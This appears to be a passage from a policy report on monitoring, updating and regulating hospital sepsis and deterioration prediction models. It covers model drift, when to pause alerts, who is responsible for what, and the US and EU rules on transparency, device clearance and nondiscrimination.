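*A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2019) presents a test for choosing between leaving a model alone, recalibrating it in one of several ways, and fully refitting it. The test draws repeated samples from recent patients to estimate how well each option would predict for new ones. It recommends the simplest option that is not significantly less accurate than the best.

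In simulations, the test generally recommended no update when nothing had changed, and no update or a modest recalibration when only the mix of patients had changed. It recommended an intercept shift when the event rate had changed, and a refit when the relation between the inputs and the outcome had changed. The recommended updates calibrated the model at least as well as more complex ones did.

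The researchers also tried the method on two models for patients at American veterans' hospitals. With few recent patients, it sometimes recommended a simpler update than later results justified. This caution is a reasonable default, but a small hospital shouldn't take a recommendation of "no update" as proof that its model is sound. The test result can also look the same whether a model is failing or clinicians have acted on its predictions and prevented the outcomes, so the hospital must first check whether treatment has altered the outcomes.

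Refitting can introduce new errors too. Guan and colleagues describe "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model updated with data from new patients becomes less accurate for patients it used to predict well, such as those with rare conditions or in particular groups. Developers can reduce the risk by including data from earlier patients when they retrain the model, or by leaving some parts of the model unchanged. This loss of accuracy may not show in the overall AUROC, because few of the patients it covers have a given rare condition.

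Refitting a model on a fixed schedule is hard to justify unless its performance declines quickly. Guan and colleagues cite a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland, in which models predicting death stayed effective for more than a year after training and then gradually became less accurate.

A refitted or replaced model needs its own silent run, since the old threshold may not suit its scores. The hospital should keep the previous version ready to restore and restart its control charts from a new baseline.

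### When to stop at once

A slow fall in PPV gives a hospital time to investigate. Some faults call for switching off the alerts the same day:

- A score has contributed to serious harm, or nearly did, and the same thing could happen to the next patient.
- An important input is missing or wrong for many patients, and nobody can fix it within hours.
- The software attaches scores to the wrong patients or runs the wrong version of the model.
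- Alerts are so numerous that the response team arrives late at emergencies, the kind of overload that led Michigan to pause its sepsis alerts in 2020.

Pausing an alert briefly does little harm if its benefit is modest. The sepsis model at the example hospital prevents three deaths a year, so a one-week pause would lead to about 0.06 additional deaths on average, or one for every 17 such pauses. A pause of several months would do more harm, so the hospital should set a date for deciding whether to repair the model or withdraw it.

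During the pause, the model can keep scoring patients without sending alerts, which lets the team test a repair. Staff need to know that the alerts are off, or they may be reassured when none appears. They also need a backup, such as NEWS2 and the usual rules for calling the rapid response team.

Someone on duty at night, such as the response team's manager, needs the authority to stop a model's alerts without asking permission, because a safety committee that meets quarterly can't make that decision in time. Restarting the alerts can wait until the model's owner has found the cause of the failure and checked the repair on test patients.

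### Who answers for what

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Inputs, weights, training data and new versions | Accurate documentation, a clear definition of the outcome, and notice before changes |
| Hospital leadership | The purchase, the staffing and the protocol that follows an alert | Local testing, a response that staff can carry out, and money for monitoring |
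| Model owner | The threshold, monitoring and repairs | Finding faults, choosing the repair and stopping the alerts |
| Clinician | The patient's assessment and treatment | A sound decision with the information available, and reporting scores that look wrong |

This division of responsibility is based on who can prevent each kind of error. It describes good practice, and a court could assign legal liability differently. When the laboratory in the earlier example renamed its lactate test, the doctor saw a plausible score and had no way to detect the fault. The vendor may not have known about the new name. Only the hospital could have caught the error, and only if it had assigned someone to check for such changes.

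A clinician can't take full responsibility for a decision that a protocol requires. The Nevada nurse who refused to give fluids after a sepsis flag was correcting an error in the hospital's rule.

Owens and colleagues found in interviews that the model owner's role is the easiest to leave unfilled. Naming one person as owner, with a deputy, solves part of this problem, but the owner also needs paid time for the work.

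#### What a hospital can't inspect

A hospital usually can't see a proprietary model's weights, code or training data, and it may not know how the software fills in missing values. It can still test the model by scoring made-up patients who differ in only one respect, such as whether a doctor has ordered antibiotics. These tests show how the score changes, but not why the developers built the model that way or which patients were missing from the training data.

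In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable*, researcher Nigam Shah argues that vendors have a financial incentive to train a model once and sell it many times, even though it may not work well in a new setting. He thinks hospitals should insist on the procedures for training and testing a model on their own patients. Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model partly meets this demand, since hospitals can train it locally. But local training also makes responsibility less clear, because the vendor and hospital can dispute whether the model's design or the hospital's data is to blame for poor performance.

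### How many hospitals test their models

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 65% of hospitals in a 2023 national survey used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 79% used models from the company that supplied their record system, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy on their own patients, and only 44% had evaluated them for bias.

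Hospitals were more likely to do this testing if they had developed their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a health system. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that the researchers found the results "concerning". Hospitals with little money that buy a finished model depend most on the vendor's figures and are least likely to check them.

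Later federal figures are higher. ASTP's 2025 brief reported that 82% of hospitals with predictive AI evaluated it for accuracy in 2024, and 74% evaluated it for bias. Some of the increase may be real, but a hospital could apparently count toward the 82% even if it tested only a scheduling tool and not its sepsis alert.

### Transparency rules in the United States

Some Medicare programs require hospitals to use record software certified under a federal scheme run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). Since January 2025, certified software that supplies a predictive tool has had to show users 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these attributes cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known limits, its training data, its accuracy and how the developer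 will maintain it. ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that the requirement also applies to other developers' tools if the record vendor supplies them as part of the certified product.

ONC is now ending this requirement. In October 2026 it finalized a rule, HTI-5, that removes 14 of the program's 60 criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). For predictive tools, the rule removes the source attributes, the vendor's duty to manage the tool's risks, and the duty to keep both up to date (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

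GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the rule's effective date as December 28, 2026, so in early December the old requirement is still in force and hospitals have a few weeks to save a copy of the attributes for every model they use.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms falls under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the labels' main readers are the hospital teams that buy and oversee models.

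That objection is strong. A nurse answering an alert has no use for a description of the training data, but a committee choosing a sepsis model needs one. For example, a buyer of version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model needed to know how Epic had determined when sepsis began. The expected savings of $1.55 billion don't settle the question, because that estimate covers the whole rule.

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 attributes in their purchase contracts and again with every model update. A large health system can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and is also less likely to have tested the model itself.

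### The FDA's position on decision support

In the United States, software that guides diagnosis or treatment is a medical device unless it meets four criteria, which Congress set in 2016. The FDA explains how it reads them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it revised in January 2026. To escape regulation as a device, the software must:

- not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor
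- work from medical information, such as laboratory results or clinical guidelines
- support a clinician's decision without directing it
- let the clinician review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

According to the FDA, vital signs that staff measure at separate moments generally don't count as a pattern, while a continuous stream of measurements does. Most ward scores could therefore meet the first criterion, because they use readings that nurses take every few hours, but a model that uses data from continuous heart and breathing monitors could not.

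The fourth criterion is the main obstacle for sepsis and deterioration alerts. The FDA reasons that people who have to act urgently rely too much on automated advice because they have no time to weigh other information. At a public briefing in March 2026, FDA officials gave the example of software that estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events from a few measurements. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules for this software, but it remains a regulated device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

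By this reasoning, an alert that predicts sepsis within hours is a device, and CITI Program lists time-critical sepsis alerts among the guidance's examples of devices. A model that predicts readmission within 30 days or death within a year is more likely to avoid regulation. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the new guidance no longer strictly bars risk scores from the exemption.

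The guidance is not binding. In it, the FDA says it won't enforce the rules for otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate. National Law Review points out that the agency doesn't explain how it will decide when that is the case.

#### Changes to a regulated model

A vendor normally needs a new FDA review for a significant change to a device, which could discourage it from repairing a drifting model. The FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans, final since December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, explains how a vendor can get planned changes authorized in advance. The vendor submits a plan with its original application, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the vendor can make those changes without another application.

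A plan can allow different changes at different hospitals, so it could cover local recalibration or retraining. It can't cover a change that gives the product a new purpose, such as using an emergency department model to decide who leaves intensive care.

### Nondiscrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers paper flowcharts as well as software, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, so it would include a NEWS2 chart.

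Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. A sepsis model that uses age would be one example. The commercial model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race as an input, so a hospital that only checked lists of inputs would miss the risk of discrimination. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a model.

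A federal court struck down the 2024 nondiscrimination rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025. In June 2026, HHS (2026), the federal health department, announced that the core protections remained in effect, and in November Nonalgorithmic still described the rule as a federal safeguard. Enforcement is less certain. The American College of Radiology noted that the department had changed its priorities, reorganized, and removed several online resources for complying with the rule.

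### The European Union

European law has no direct equivalent of the American exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally at least a class IIa device, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death, as it could with a sepsis alert. Hospitals may build and use their own devices under lighter rules if, among other conditions, no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs.

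The EU's AI Act treats AI in devices that need independent assessment as high-risk, which adds duties concerning training data, records, human oversight and monitoring. As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The Act originally set their start date as August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it by a year.

### Should sepsis and deterioration scores need clearance?

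The FDA has authorized several risk prediction products, including CLEW Medical's intensive care model in 2021 and Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore and AgileMD's eCART in 2024. Epic's sepsis and deterioration models spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance. Two hospitals can therefore use scores for the same purpose even though the FDA has reviewed only one of the scores.

Critics of regulation question whether the FDA has the authority it claims. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, said the agency's 2022 guidance held back innovation and imposed conditions that were arguably not in the statute. A practical objection is that version 2 of the Epic model needed very different thresholds at different hospitals, and none of them could have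 learned from federal review which threshold to use or how well the model would rank their patients.

FDA clearance doesn't establish that a score helps patients. Manufacturers bring most devices of this kind to market by showing that they are about as safe and effective as an existing one, and the FDA does not normally require a trial that measures deaths. Some hospitals might also give up a useful score if clearance raised its price.

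One argument for regulation is that some hospitals don't test their models. In the 2023 survey, 39% of hospitals with predictive models did not report testing accuracy on their own patients. A federal reviewer could examine the vendor's definition of sepsis and the timing of its predictions once, on behalf of every buyer. Device makers must also report deaths and serious injuries linked to their products, which could reveal failures too rare for any one hospital to recognize.

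The Michigan experiment gives some support to the FDA's concern about urgent decisions, because biased models misled clinicians even when the clinicians could see what the models had relied on. This result also casts doubt on the exemption itself, which rests on the assumption that clinicians who can see the basis for a recommendation will judge it independently.

The arguments against clearance mainly show that it can't replace local testing. They are less persuasive against outside review of any kind, because many errors in version 1's published accuracy came from Epic's own choices and were the same for every customer. Review would be most useful if it required vendors to publish how they defined the outcome, which scores they counted and how accuracy varied between hospitals. ONC's labels covered some of this information, and after December 28 a hospital that uses an uncleared model will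 have to get it from the vendor by contract.
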